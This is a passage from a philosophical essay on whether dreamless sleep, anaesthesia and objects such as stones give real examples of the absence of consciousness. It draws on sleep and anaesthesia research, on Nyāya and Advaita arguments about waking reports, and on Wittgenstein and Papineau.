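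*We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* (Stucky, 2025) traces the method of waking sleepers and asking what they experienced to 1937, when researchers woke a person from deep sleep by twisting a doorknob and the sleeper reported that someone had made a noise like a train. In a large study in the 1950s, people reported dreams after 80% of awakenings from REM sleep but only 7% of awakenings from non-REM sleep, so non-REM sleep seemed a safe example of unconsciousness. David Foulkes then asked "What was going through your mind?" instead of "What were you dreaming?" and got reports of experience after as many as 70% of non-REM awakenings. The wording of the question may explain much of the apparent unconsciousness.

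Researchers now usually sort sleepers' answers into three types. In a report of experience, the sleeper remembers something specific. In a report of experience without recall, often called a white dream, she is sure that she experienced something but cannot say what. In a report of no experience, she remembers nothing and has no impression of having experienced anything.

*A dream EEG and mentation database* (2025) describes the DREAM database, which pools 20 studies with 505 participants and 2,643 awakenings. Each entry pairs a brain recording of at least the last 20 seconds before waking with a report in one of the three categories, or in a combination of them where the original study did not separate them. The table gives results for 1,550 of the awakenings.

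| Stage before waking | No experience | Experience without recall | Experience | Awakenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 11% | 1% | 88% | 110 |
| N2 | 36% | 8% | 56% | 861 |
| N3 | 41% | 11% | 48% | 64 |
| REM | 17% | 2% | 81% | 515 |

People woken from deeper non-REM sleep were more likely to report no experience, as the default view would predict. But even in N3, they did so after fewer than half of the 64 awakenings, a small sample. The database's compilers warn that such a report may mean either that the sleeper was unconscious or that she had an experience and forgot it.

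Brain recordings have not yet settled which it was. The compilers trained a program to predict from EEG whether a sleeper would report an experience. Given one recording of each kind from non-REM sleep, the best version would tell them apart about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For REM sleep, the figure was about 70%.

Stucky reviewed 69 awakening studies published since 2000 and found signs that forgetting accounts for a good part of the blank reports. The rate of recalled experiences was about ten percentage points higher in studies that woke people by calling their names than in studies that used an alarm or another sound. How someone is woken cannot change whether she was having an experience a moment earlier, so the difference must come from what she can remember or report. But the result is only just statistically significant, and it comes from comparing different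 studies, so laboratories that call people by name may also differ from the others in other ways. Waking the same people by both methods in random order would be a better test.

Recall was also about 14 points higher when people slept at home than in a laboratory. This is weaker evidence of forgetting, since people may dream more at home.

Stucky found no significant difference in blank reports between N2 and N3. Because N3 has far more slow waves, this fits poorly with the common idea that slow waves switch consciousness off. Stucky suggests that experiences in both stages may often be too faint for the sleeper to store, but concludes that existing studies cannot show how many blank reports reflect an absence of experience.

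### A sense of presence

Michalak, Marzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*, asked a further question of people who reported nothing. Forty-four healthy adults each spent four nights in the laboratory wearing a 256-electrode cap. An alarm woke them repeatedly, always from N2 sleep, and they said what had been going through their minds just before it sounded. The 1,024 awakenings produced 432 reports of experience, 364 of experience without recall and 228 of no experience.

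When a participant reported no experience, the researchers asked whether they had felt a sense of presence, meaning a feeling of being alive, or of perceiving the present moment or the passage of time. They classed a "yes" as a minimal conscious experience and a "no" as unconsciousness. Averaged across participants, they classed only about half of the reports of no experience as unconsciousness. On those averages, participants thought they had been completely unconscious before only about one awakening in ten.

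Guessing would also produce roughly half, since the question had two possible answers. Michalak and colleagues mention no option for people who could not tell, so participants who had no idea might have picked either. People are also inclined to answer "yes", since few would readily deny having felt alive. A "no" does not show that someone was unconscious either, because a person who says that she did not feel present has said only that she found no such feeling when she looked back.

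The participants had learned the definitions from a manual that the experimenters read to them, and had practised the questionnaire at home every morning for a week. This training probably helped them notice a faint state that they might otherwise have called nothing. They also learned from it that the researchers thought such a state possible.

But pure guessing does not fit the other answers well. Participants rated their sleep as shallower after reporting a sense of presence than after reporting either unconsciousness or a dream, and they felt sleepiest after reporting unconsciousness. If they had answered the question about presence at random, their ratings should have been similar after reports of presence and reports of unconsciousness.

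So the answers probably carry some information, though perhaps not about experience. A person who wakes with the impression that she slept lightly may conclude that she must have been present. The sleepers also rated their sleep after answering the question about presence, so they may have chosen ratings to match. To help separate these possibilities, researchers could ask the same sleepers about another faint feeling that nobody expects in sleep and see whether half of them claim that too.

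Participants varied widely around the averages. The standard deviation of the share of blank reports classed as unconsciousness was 37 percentage points, so some participants nearly always said they had been unconscious and others hardly ever did. People may differ that much in how they sleep, but they may also understand the question differently.

The method seems to affect the earlier categories too. In N2 sleep, 36% of reports in the DREAM database are of no experience and 8% are of experience without recall, while Michalak and colleagues found about 22% and 36%. Their participants seem to have been much readier to say they had forgotten something, perhaps because the training had made them familiar with that answer. Dreamless sleep isn't a very secure negative example when the amount people report depends this much on the questionnaire.

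### Sleepwalkers who remember nothing

In some sleep disorders, onlookers can see that something is happening. Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, studied patients who sleepwalk or have related conditions, in which a person partly wakes from non-REM sleep and may talk, gesture or get up. In the laboratory nobody left the bed, but patients opened their eyes, looked around in confusion and searched the sheets. Right after each episode, an examiner called them by name and interviewed them.

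Patients reported an experience in 32 of 57 interviews, and the experiences were often alarming. One patient had been trying to save ladybirds from dying. In another 14 interviews, patients reported an experience but could not recall its content. After the remaining 11 episodes, patients reported no experience, though they had talked during nine of them and looked afraid during four. One man said he had only turned over in bed, but he had sat up with a frightened face.

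Either the man had no experience of fear while showing its outward signs, or he was afraid and lost all memory of it within moments. The brain recordings slightly favour the first possibility. Areas at the back of the brain were more active before episodes that patients later described as experiences than before episodes for which they reported no experience. There was weaker evidence of the same pattern when patients were sure they had had an experience but had forgotten its content. Remembering the content was associated with activity in a part of the right temporal lobe that is important for memory. If patients who reported no experience had simply forgotten one, their recordings should have looked more like those from the forgotten experiences.

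Eleven episodes is a small sample, however, and the evidence is partly circular. Researchers treat activity at the back of the brain as a sign of consciousness in sleep because sleepers who showed it in earlier studies reported experiences. If some blank reports in those studies were wrong, the brain sign is based partly on wrong data.

### Anaesthesia and amnesia

General anaesthesia looks like a better negative example than sleep, but patients' reports of it cannot establish that experience was absent. Odor (2026), in *Accidental awareness during general anaesthesia*, writes that most patients remember a total blackout and feel that no time has passed. Anaesthetists aim to prevent memory as well as experience, and most of their drugs impair memory at doses too low to cause anaesthesia. A patient who was conscious for part of the operation but formed no memory of it would describe the same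 blackout.

An anaesthetic can sedate without impairing memory. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* reviews experiments with etomidate, an anaesthetic that impairs memory in ordinary mice. Mice that lacked one component of a receptor the drug acts on did not have the memory loss, but etomidate sedated them as much as it did other mice. The drug therefore seems to affect memory partly by a separate route. For surgical patients, the worry is the reverse, that a drug will block memory without making the patient unconscious.

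Anaesthetists can look for such patients with the isolated forearm technique. They inflate a blood-pressure cuff around one arm before injecting the paralysing drug, so that the drug cannot reach the hand, and then ask the patient to squeeze. Earlier research had suggested that as many as 37% of patients might respond after a painful stimulus. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports a much lower rate from an international study of 260 adults, tested just after a breathing tube was inserted into the windpipe. Twelve of them (4.6%) responded, and five of the twelve squeezed again to signal pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation.

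Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues repeated the test with 338 people aged 18 to 40, a group that seemed more likely to respond. Thirty-seven (11%) did, women about twice as often as men. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022), nobody remembered the commands afterwards, though one participant clearly recalled the surgery. Without the cuff, almost all of these people would have seemed unconscious to the surgeon and, later, to themselves.

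A squeeze may not prove that the patient was conscious, however. Lennertz and colleagues also spoke nonsense statements to the patients. Thirteen patients responded to a command but not to nonsense, and four did the reverse. This is only weak evidence that patients understood the words, since most of the 37 either responded to nonsense or did not clearly distinguish it from a command. Odor mentions another interpretation, called dysanaesthesia, in which patients can respond to speech without consciously perceiving the surgery. This is hard to reconcile with the second squeezes for pain, at least in the patients who gave them.

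The reported share of patients who remember being awake depends on whether researchers ask them directly. Odor puts it at one or two in a thousand when they do. A large audit in the United Kingdom and Ireland, which counted only cases that patients reported on their own, found one in 19,600.

People who are clearly awake can lose memories in the same way. Propofol, a common anaesthetic, often hurts as it enters the vein, and many patients react to the pain as the drug takes effect. *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain* reports that only about 10% of patients remembered the pain the next day.

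Waking volunteers from anaesthetic drugs and interviewing them at once leaves less time for forgetting. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, 39 healthy men received propofol or another sedative until they stopped responding. When researchers woke and interviewed them, most described experiences, usually with no awareness of the room. Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025), in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, woke 20 volunteers from deep propofol sedation by calling their names loudly and squeezing a shoulder muscle. The 52 awakenings yielded 24 reports of experience, including one of being part of a wolf pack, and only five of no experience.

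The other 23 awakenings produced no usable answer. Bajwa and colleagues exclude these when they say that 82% of the interpretable reports described an experience. If none of the 23 silent or mumbling volunteers had experienced anything, the rate over all awakenings would be 46%, and if all of them had, it would be 90%. The people hardest to wake are also the most likely to have been unconscious, so the true figure may well be nearer the lower end. Even so, people can evidently have experiences while sedation makes them unresponsive.

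### Meditators and cessation

Trained sleepers might be better witnesses than ordinary ones. Windt and colleagues mention experienced meditators who report "witnessing sleep", a state in which they remain aware while thoughts, images and the sense of self are absent. These reports resemble the sense of presence that Michalak and colleagues asked about, but the meditators have spent years practising attention to their own minds. Stucky suggests that familiarity with such states may help people recognise experiences that others would miss. However, years of practice in a tradition that describes such a state could also lead people to expect it, and then to describe ordinary light sleep as witnessing sleep.

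Some meditators report the opposite, a complete gap. Buddhist traditions describe cessation, in which all experience stops during deep meditation and later resumes. The meditator attends closely to her own mind immediately before and after the gap, but she does not claim to have observed the gap itself, since observing it would have been an experience. Cessation therefore doesn't supply the negative example the definition needs. She can describe only the last moment before the gap, the first moment after it, and perhaps how abrupt the change was. Her attention makes ordinary forgetfulness a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out an experience that left no memory. Cessation is better evidence than a night's sleep that experience can stop, but it is no more help in describing what the absence of experience is like.

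### What a report of "nothing" can establish

When a person wakes and says that there was nothing, the safest conclusion is that she cannot now find any trace of an experience. She may have had none, or she may have had one that her brain did not store, that the alarm made her forget, or that she did not count as an experience. Whether she remembers being unconscious or infers it is also disputed, but the answer does not affect how much evidence her report provides.

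Estimates of how often sleepers are unconscious depend on how often conscious sleepers forget their experiences. Suppose that unconscious sleepers always report nothing, and that conscious sleepers report nothing a fraction *f* of the time. If *u* is the share of awakenings that interrupted unconsciousness, the share of blank reports is *u* + (1 − *u*)*f*. In the DREAM database that share is 36% for N2. If conscious sleepers never forget, *f* is 0 and every blank report comes from an unconscious sleeper. If they report nothing 20% of the time, *u* is 20%, and five in nine blank reports come from unconscious sleepers. If they report nothing 36% of the time, the data are compatible with no sleeper having been unconscious.

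More awakenings of the same kind would make the 36% more precise but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about *f*. Finding *f* requires a sign of consciousness that doesn't depend on later memory, which the forearm technique tries to provide. If squeezing a hand on request shows consciousness, then *f* was close to 1 in the 2017 study, since none of the patients questioned afterwards remembered anything. *f* is presumably much lower for someone who wakes gently, without drugs, and answers within seconds. A blank report is therefore fairly good evidence that such a person was unconscious, but very weak evidence that a surgical patient was.

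Researchers can reasonably believe that some sleep is unconscious without being able to confidently identify a particular stretch of it. That may be enough for teaching the word, since a learner needs only the idea of a time without experience. But the learner must already have that idea. Michalak and colleagues had to explain their terms to participants before the first night in the laboratory, because people who did not know what counted as an experience could not have said whether their sleep contained one.

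## How a sleeper can know that she was unconscious

People often wake up and say that they slept well and knew nothing until morning. This is odd, because by their own account they could not have noticed anything during the night. Either they remember knowing nothing, in which case they must have been aware in some way while asleep, or they have worked it out since waking. Indian philosophers argued about this for more than a thousand years, usually starting from the same sentence. *Sleep as a State of Consciousness in Advaita Vedānta* (Sharma, 2004) gives it as *sukham aham asvāpsam, na kiñcid avediṣam*, "I slept happily, I did not know anything."

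If a sleeper who reports dreamless sleep is remembering it, then dreamless sleep is not an example of unconsciousness, and she may never find one in her own life. If she is inferring that she slept without dreaming, she can know that she was unconscious without having experienced it.

### The argument from memory

Yoga, the philosophical school based on Patañjali's *Yoga Sūtras*, held that she is remembering, as did Advaita Vedānta, which teaches that the self is pure consciousness. Vyāsa gives an early version of the argument in his commentary on the *Yoga Sūtras*, from the third or fourth century. He notes that people wake with different impressions of the night. One slept well and has a calm mind, another slept badly and cannot concentrate, and another slept in a stupor and has heavy limbs. He argues that they could not have such memories unless they had experienced something while asleep.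 Śaṅkara, the most influential Advaita philosopher, also wrote of waking "with the remembrance that we slept happily and knew nothing", in a passage quoted by the blogger ombhurbhuva (2015).

The argument has four steps:

1. On waking, the sleeper knows directly, without working it out, that she knew nothing.
2. Direct knowledge of one's own past is memory.
3. Nobody can remember what they never experienced.
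4. So she experienced knowing nothing while she was asleep.

The conclusion is not contradictory if "knew nothing" means "was aware of no object", as both schools understood it. On this view, someone awake is aware of the things around her and a dreamer is aware of images, while in dreamless sleep awareness continues without an object. Bhattacharya and Malvania add in *Advaita Vedanta* that if the sleeper had no mental states, her awareness of their absence cannot have been a mental state either. Advaita philosophers accept this because they distinguish consciousness from the thoughts and feelings that come and go in it.

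The first step is the easiest to doubt, because knowledge can seem direct when it isn't. Someone who opens the curtains and sees a wet street knows at once that it has rained, but she inferred this without noticing, since she did not see the rain. Vyāsa's examples fit this explanation well, because each mentions a present feeling, such as a calm mind or heavy limbs, that the person could infer from when she wakes.

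### The Nyāya inference

The Nyāya school, best known for its work on logic and evidence, held that a sleeper has no consciousness at all in dreamless sleep and knows this by inference. Its philosophers set out inferences in five steps. Their stock example is a person who sees smoke on a hill and convinces a companion that there is a fire.

| Step | Fire on the hill | Dreamless sleep |
|---|---|---|
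| Claim | There is fire on the hill. | I knew nothing while I was in dreamless sleep. |
| Reason | There is smoke on the hill. | I was in a special state, not awake; or my senses and mind had stopped working. |
| General rule | Wherever there is smoke, there is fire. | Whenever I am in that condition, I know nothing. |
| Example | A kitchen | Fainting, or a blow to the head |
| Conclusion | So there is fire on the hill. | So I knew nothing while I was in dreamless sleep. |

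The last step repeats the first because the speaker has now given grounds for it. The example supports the general rule with a case that both people accept. Nyāya philosophers thought the steps show why the waker's belief is justified, just as someone can justify a belief that it rained by mentioning the wet street. They did not think that anyone goes through these steps on waking.

If the inference works, a sleeper can know afterwards that she was unconscious without having been aware of it at the time. Similarly, a person who finds a candle burnt down to the holder knows that it went out in the night, though she did not see it happen.

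### Circularity and regress

Advaita philosophers replied that the sleeper cannot know that the reason in the second step is true. If she says that she was in a special state, that state must be dreamless sleep, since dreamers are also asleep and are aware of a great deal. But if she knows that her sleep was dreamless only because she knew nothing during it, she has assumed the conclusion.

She might instead say she can tell that her senses and mind had stopped working because they feel rested now. People learn that smoke is a sign of fire by seeing the two together. To learn that feeling rested is a sign of inactive senses, she would have to have known on some occasion that her senses were inactive, and then felt rested. But she was asleep whenever they were inactive, so she has never observed this. If she infers it from some other sign, she needs a reason to trust that sign too, and so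 on without end.

The example of fainting has a similar weakness. Nobody who faints observes her own lack of awareness, whereas both people can see the fire in a kitchen. An Advaita philosopher therefore has no more reason to accept that a person who has fainted is unconscious than to accept that a dreamless sleeper is.

These objections work against the two reasons in the table, but the Advaita philosopher needs to rule out every reason the sleeper could give. *'I do not know' is bhāvarūpa ajnana*, a mailing-list summary of the traditional arguments, gives another. On waking, she remembers herself but no experience from the interval, and the explanation is that she had none. This reason doesn't assume that she was unconscious, because she can tell that she remembers no experience just by trying to remember one.

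### Noticing an absence afterwards

Gaṅgeśa, a fourteenth-century Nyāya philosopher, explained how this kind of inference works in ordinary cases. Beaulieu gives an example in *Gaṅgeśa on Absence in Retrospect*. Someone asks you whether a colleague was at a talk. You weren't looking for her at the time, so you didn't notice her absence. But you don't recall seeing her, and you would if she had been there, so you infer that she wasn't.

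The same reasoning applies to sleep. The sleeper recalls no experience and assumes she would recall one if she had had it, so she infers that she had none. Her evidence is her present lack of memory, which she can notice. But people forget many of their experiences in sleep, and surgical patients may forget nearly all of their experiences during surgery, so the assumption that she would recall an experience is much less secure than it was for the talk. Her case is more like failing to recall a colleague who might have sat at the back of a dark hall. Advaita philosophers were therefore right to object that remembering nothing doesn't prove that there was nothing, but their objection makes the inference uncertain, not circular.

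The sleeper also needs a reason to think that there was an interval. Bhattacharya and Malvania describe one that an opponent of Advaita could give. Her memory of lying in bed and her present experience together reveal the gap between them, as a ring reveals the empty space inside it. This explains how she could know of a gap that she never experienced. But she would have the same memory and present experience if she had been conscious and forgotten it.

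### Whether anyone experiences the absence of consciousness

Nyāya philosophers held that people literally perceive absences, so someone who looks at a bare floor sees that there is no pot on it. But nobody could perceive the absence of her own consciousness while she was unconscious, because perception requires consciousness.

The sixteenth-century Advaita philosopher Madhusūdana used a version of this point against Vyāsa-tīrtha, who belonged to a rival, dualist school of Vedānta. According to Dasgupta's *A History of Indian Philosophy Volume 4* (1949), Vyāsa-tīrtha held that "I did not know anything" reports a plain lack of knowledge, which the waker may infer from her physical condition. Madhusūdana replied that knowing that one has no knowledge is itself knowledge, so the claim contradicts itself. He concluded that the experience of ignorance must be of something positive, a kind of darkness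 that covers things and that consciousness can witness.

A sleeper who wakes at eight can know without contradiction that she had no knowledge at three o'clock. Madhusūdana's objection is convincing only for reports in the present tense, since nobody can truthfully report "I have no knowledge", just as nobody can truthfully report "I am in dreamless sleep".

Nobody ever experiences the absence of consciousness, but it doesn't follow that consciousness is never absent, because things can happen that nobody witnesses. For example, some meetings have had no attendance, even though nobody has ever attended one of those meetings.

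Vyāsa-tīrtha raised a strong objection. Both sides thought that an experience leaves a trace when it passes, and that this trace produces the later memory. According to Advaita, the consciousness that witnesses dreamless sleep is eternal and never passes, so it should leave no trace, and nobody should be able to remember it. Advaita philosophers disagreed about how to respond. According to Dasgupta's *History of Indian Philosophy* (1922), Śaṅkara's pupil Sureśvara denied that people remember their ignorance in dreamless sleep. The *Vivaraṇa*, the founding text of a later branch of Advaita, followed Yoga and accepted a special state of mind during sleep, which can end and leave a trace. But if dreamless sleep includes a state of mind, remembering it is no evidence for a consciousness that exists apart from all states of mind.

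It is also unclear who remembers. Advaita philosophers held that a person's sense of "I" stops working in dreamless sleep, yet the waker says "*I* did not know anything". They answered that the sense of "I" returns on waking, and the waker then attributes to herself a lingering impression of ignorance. But if she adds the "I" to her report after waking, an opponent can ask how she knows that she didn't add the rest then too.

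ombhurbhuva thinks that modern readers take all this talk of memory too literally. On this reading, Śaṅkara mentions memory as a first approximation, which he later corrects, because dreamless sleep has nobody in it to have an experience. That may be the better interpretation of Śaṅkara, but it makes the waker's sentence an illustration of a doctrine rather than evidence for it.

### What depends on each school's view of the self

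Nyāya and Advaita both held that the same self falls asleep and wakes up. Nyāya took the self to be a non-physical substance that is conscious only when the senses and mind are working on some object, so it can continue to exist without being conscious. Advaita held that the self *is* consciousness, so if consciousness stopped, the self would stop too.

This is why Advaita cannot allow even a moment of unconsciousness during the night. The waker's sentence cannot establish this, because she might say the same thing if she had been conscious only for the last ten minutes before waking. Nyāya's denial that awareness could exist without an object also comes from its general theory of the mind, and sleepers' reports do not establish it. The two claims that matter most here do not depend on either view of the self. One is that waking knowledge of sleep seems direct, and the other is that failing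 to recall an experience is some evidence that there wasn't one.

Everyone accepts that people resume their identity on waking, and Sharma quotes an argument for the Advaita view that starts from this fact. If consciousness had broken off during the night, the argument goes, they could not do so. But a bookmark lets a reader resume a novel at the right page without having read on in the meantime, and a sleeping brain could similarly preserve a person's memories and plans without any experience. Sharma notes that Buddhist philosophers took the apparent break in sleep to illustrate their own view that consciousness is a series of connected events with gaps.

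The 2001 article *Dreamless Sleep and Some Related Philosophical Issues* reaches a conclusion close to Advaita's with different arguments. Following Leibniz, it suggests that a sleeper always has some perceptions, however indistinct, and it cites psychoanalytic opinion that mental activity never stops during sleep. But mental activity need not be conscious. The brain strengthens new memories in deep sleep, and researchers generally think the sleeper experiences nothing while this happens.

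### Thompson's reconstruction and Windt's commentary

The philosopher Evan Thompson brought the Indian debate into discussions of sleep science. In *Steps Toward a Neurophenomenology of Conscious Sleep* (2015), he aims to challenge the default view that consciousness disappears in dreamless sleep. He thinks some phases of dreamless sleep may be conscious, but does not accept the Advaita view that all of them must be. He also leaves out Advaita's eternal self, and suggests that a dreamless sleeper may have only a basic feeling of being alive, which would depend on the body.

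Thompson explains memory of such a state with Edmund Husserl's idea of retention, the awareness people have of what has just happened. Someone listening to a tune is still aware of the previous note as she hears the next one, without having to recall it. Someone waking up might be aware of the state she is leaving in the same way. This makes the claim to direct knowledge more plausible, since she would not have to remember something from hours ago, but it limits that knowledge to the last moments of sleep.

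One objection is that apparent memories can be false. People seem to remember events from early childhood that they know about only from photographs or their parents' stories. A sleeper's brain might likewise register her breathing and warmth without her experiencing them, and give her the impression on waking that the night was peaceful. Thompson answers that the argument requires only that some such impressions could be genuine memories. This shows that conscious dreamless sleep is possible, but showing that anyone has ever had it would require at least one impression that we have good reason to think is a memory.

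Jennifer Windt, who later wrote the 2016 paper on dreamless sleep with Thompson and Tore Nielsen, raised this problem in a commentary on Thompson's article. She proposed to solve it as dream researchers do, by collecting reports immediately after waking and asking better questions. She also noted that "I knew nothing" can mean either that the sleeper had no experience or that she had an experience with no object. Windt's candidate for such an experience is a bare sense of "now" and of time passing.

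Windt argues that researchers who trust reports of dreams should, under the same conditions, trust reports of no experience equally, because otherwise they could not say which stages of sleep contain dreams. This seems too strong. A person's report that she saw her colleague at a talk is usually better evidence than a report that she didn't, because it is easier to miss someone than to see someone who isn't there. It is probably also easier to forget a faint experience than to invent a detailed one. Researchers need reports of no experience to carry some weight, but not as much as reports of dreams.

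### People who misjudge their sleep

People with insomnia can misjudge their own sleep. When researchers wake them from what brain recordings classify as sleep, they often say they were already awake. They also tend to overestimate how long they took to fall asleep and underestimate how long they slept. This is called sleep-state misperception. People without insomnia may make the opposite mistake and feel refreshed after a night that recordings show was restless.

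These mistakes weaken the claim that people simply remember how they slept, but they don't clearly support Nyāya either. A patient who is wrong about whether she was asleep may be right that she was having experiences. Windt suggests that some of these patients may be aware during sleep and mistake that awareness for being awake. Such a patient would correctly remember being aware, but wrongly infer that she was awake because she assumes that nobody is aware while asleep.

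### Clocks, witnesses and recordings

Modern sleepers have evidence that could help answer the charge of circularity. Suppose a woman's phone rings beside her bed three times during the night. In the morning, the phone shows the missed calls, her partner says she did not stir, and an electrode cap has recorded slow waves throughout. She can establish that she was asleep and unresponsive without remembering anything or assuming that she was unconscious.

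According to Sharma, the fourteenth-century Advaita philosopher Vidyāraṇya held that neither perception nor inference from another sleeper can establish what sleep is like, so the experience of sleep must reveal itself. He was right that a person watching a sleeper sees only that she doesn't respond.

The woman still needs the general rule that people in her condition have no experiences. Researchers can support such a rule only by comparing brain recordings with what sleepers say when they wake. As Windt points out, a recording is then no better evidence than the reports researchers used to interpret it. The research therefore seems to have the same circularity that Advaita philosophers found in one person's reasoning.

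This circle is less damaging, however. People must at first have judged thermometers partly by whether they matched what felt hot and cold, but they now trust a thermometer over their own skin. They could do this because thermometers agreed with one another and made it simpler to explain when things melt and boil. If several signs of consciousness agreed, people could use them to correct memory in the same way. The hand squeezes of patients under anaesthesia already suggest that some of them had experiences they later forgot. So far, the signs agree much less well than thermometers do, so although the woman with the missed calls can be confident that she was asleep, she should be less confident that she experienced nothing.

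### What each answer means for defining consciousness

If Nyāya is broadly right, people can know that they lacked consciousness without having experienced this. The diarist who writes "C" when she is conscious can then be right to leave a gap for part of last night. That period gives her a contrast with consciousness from her own life, though she can describe it only from the outside, by saying when it occurred and how she knows. Her inference doesn't have to be certain to provide this contrast, since people learn and use plenty of words whose application is sometimes in doubt.

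If Advaita is right, a diary entry such as "no C from two until three" is always false, even if she writes it on the surgeon's word. On Advaita's view, a surgeon who calls her unconscious is describing only her behaviour and her later lack of memory. Any negative example would then have to come from something other than herself.

Advaita philosophers also had a way of identifying consciousness without contrasting it with its absence. Sharma quotes a passage that compares waking, dreaming and dreamless sleep to find what they have in common. External objects appear only in waking and dream images only in dreaming, while consciousness, on this view, is present in all three. Dreamless sleep is useful here because so much else is missing from it. The diarist could not tell whether "C" meant "conscious", "mine" or "noticed", because every one of her samples was all three. If she remembered a state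 of awareness with no objects and no sense of "I", she would have a sample that was conscious but did not seem to be hers, and in which she had noticed nothing in particular. That sample might still not separate "conscious" from "now", since Windt's version of the state contains little more than a bare "now".

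## Stones, zombies and one's own death

If the Advaita philosophers are right, people will never find an example of unconsciousness in their own lives. They can still point to other things that lack consciousness, usually a stone.

### A tree, a stone and a boxer

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks whom anyone could inform by saying "I have consciousness". He finds a use for "I am conscious again", which someone who has fainted might say to a person who thinks they are still unconscious. He then notes that people call human beings conscious and deny that trees or stones are, and asks what it would be like if this were otherwise. He considers whether all human beings would then be unconscious, and answers that they would not, in the ordinary sense of the word.

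The ordinary sense of "unconscious" concerns wakefulness. A boxer lying on the canvas is unconscious because he was awake a moment ago and has stopped responding, and his trainer can see the difference. A stone was never awake, and nobody expects it to wake. A child who has learned the word from boxers and people who faint still has to learn what people mean when they say that a stone has no consciousness.

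Suppose someone tries to teach her the word by saying that she is conscious and the stone is not. The stone also isn't alive or warm, and it doesn't eat, move or answer when she speaks to it, so "conscious" might refer to any of these differences. Learning that the tree isn't conscious either would rule out "alive", and a clockwork mouse would rule out "moving". Each new example lets her reject another guess, but she can only guess from differences she can see, and nobody can see that a clockwork mouse has no experiences. She would probably end up applying the word only to creatures that behave rather like people.

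In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that we can call something conscious only if it is a living human being, or resembles or behaves like one. He asks whether anyone could imagine a stone's having consciousness, and suggests that if someone could, this might merely prove that "such image-mongery is of no interest to us". His example of a chair that thinks to itself helps to explain this. We want to know whether the chair thinks in one of its parts, in the air around it, or nowhere in particular. If it thinks nowhere in particular, it is unclear how its thinking differs from that of the chair next to it. Nobody needs to ask where a person thinks. We ask about the chair because we first want to know how it resembles a human being, and whether, for instance, its head is at the top of its back.

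A philosopher interested in phenomenal consciousness will say that the face is irrelevant, because the question is only whether the stone has the same thing she has when she is in pain. Wittgenstein compares this explanation to saying that "It is five o'clock on the sun" just means that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock. This doesn't explain the sentence, because nobody has said what would count as the same time on the sun. If "It is five o'clock on the sun" has no clear sense, neither does its negation, and a stone would be no better as an example of something without consciousness than of something with it.

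This seems too strong. Clock time doesn't apply on the sun because it depends on where the sun stands in the sky, but nobody has shown that pain similarly depends on having a body that winces. Children learn the word "pain" in situations where people wince, but a word can apply beyond the situations in which people learn it. Children learn "hot" from stoves and soup, and astronomers apply it to the centres of stars. However, astronomers had a theory of heat to guide them, and we have no agreed theory of consciousness to guide us in applying the word to stones.

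### The panpsychist's stone

A panpsychist understands the claim that stones lack consciousness but doesn't accept it as obvious. Panpsychists often argue that physicists describe only what matter does, such as how particles attract and repel one another, and leave open what matter is in itself. They suggest that matter has extremely simple experiences, because they find it hard to see how a brain could feel anything if none of its parts did.

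Many panpsychists would still deny that a stone has experiences of its own. Everyone in a football crowd has experiences, but it doesn't follow that the crowd itself has any, and a stone may likewise be just a collection of conscious particles. The stone would then still be a negative example, but a confusing one for a beginner, who would have to learn that it is not conscious although every particle in it is.

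If some panpsychists are right that a stone itself is conscious, people who learned the word partly by being told that stones aren't conscious were given a false example. That need not matter. Many children learn "fruit" from adults who tell them that a tomato isn't one, and they manage because carrots and bread really aren't fruit. But if everything is conscious, no physical object is a correct example of something that isn't, and a panpsychist who holds this must have learned what "conscious" means in some other way, presumably from having experiences. A definition that depended on stones not being conscious would also decide a live dispute in advance. Schwitzgebel, who has his own reply to the panpsychist, objected to functional definitions for a similar reason.

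### Octopuses and lobsters

Even if everyone agreed that stones are not conscious, we would learn little from that example about where consciousness stops, just as a child who had seen only a heron and a stone would not know whether a goose was a heron.

Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, calls a creature borderline conscious if it is neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious. Chin's examples include octopuses, fish, frogs, late-stage human foetuses and some patients in a vegetative state. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, places chatbots at the edge of where the word "conscious" has any use, because they talk much as people do but have no bodies.

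People expect scientists to discover whether an octopus has experiences, but nobody expects them to discover how many hairs a borderline bald man must lose to count as bald. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Chin quotes, holds that there either is or isn't something it is like to be a mouse, and that people can't settle which by choosing a definition of the mouse's experience.

Papineau, in *Theories of Consciousness*, doubts that there is always a fact to discover. He distinguishes consciousness in general from particular kinds of experience, such as pain or the taste of chocolate, just as having a shape differs from being square. People can think about pain by recalling or recognising the feeling. They can also think of it as, roughly, the state that injury causes and that makes a creature try to get away from whatever is hurting it.

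Neither way works well for consciousness in general. People can recall a pain, an itch and a sad mood, and think "one of those", but Papineau points out that a list of examples does not determine which new cases belong with them. (The list 2, 4, 8 might continue with 16, if each number is double the last, or with 14, if the gaps grow by two.) People also have almost no everyday idea of what consciousness does, whereas the scientists who worked out what water is already knew that it was wet and colourless, so they knew what sort of property to look for. Suppose researchers found that all human experiences involve the brain rhythm that Crick and Koch proposed and also guide decisions in a certain way. An octopus might have states that guide its decisions in that way without the rhythm, and our idea of consciousness does not settle whether those states would count.

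Papineau concludes that the concept of consciousness is too vague to settle whether lobsters are conscious, however much scientists learn. He thinks the question of whether they feel pain is a little less vague, because people know more about what pain does. He guesses that cows definitely feel pain, but that there may be no definite answer for lobsters.

We are convinced that a lobster must either have an inner light of consciousness or lack it, and Papineau tries to explain why. Any event can appear on television if someone points a camera at it, but someone who knew nothing about television might think that the events on the screen shared a special glow, which cameras detected. Papineau thinks that human experiences likewise need not share an inner light. They may seem special only because people can recognise them in themselves and recreate them in imagination. If so, our conviction about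 the lobster is no evidence that there is a light.

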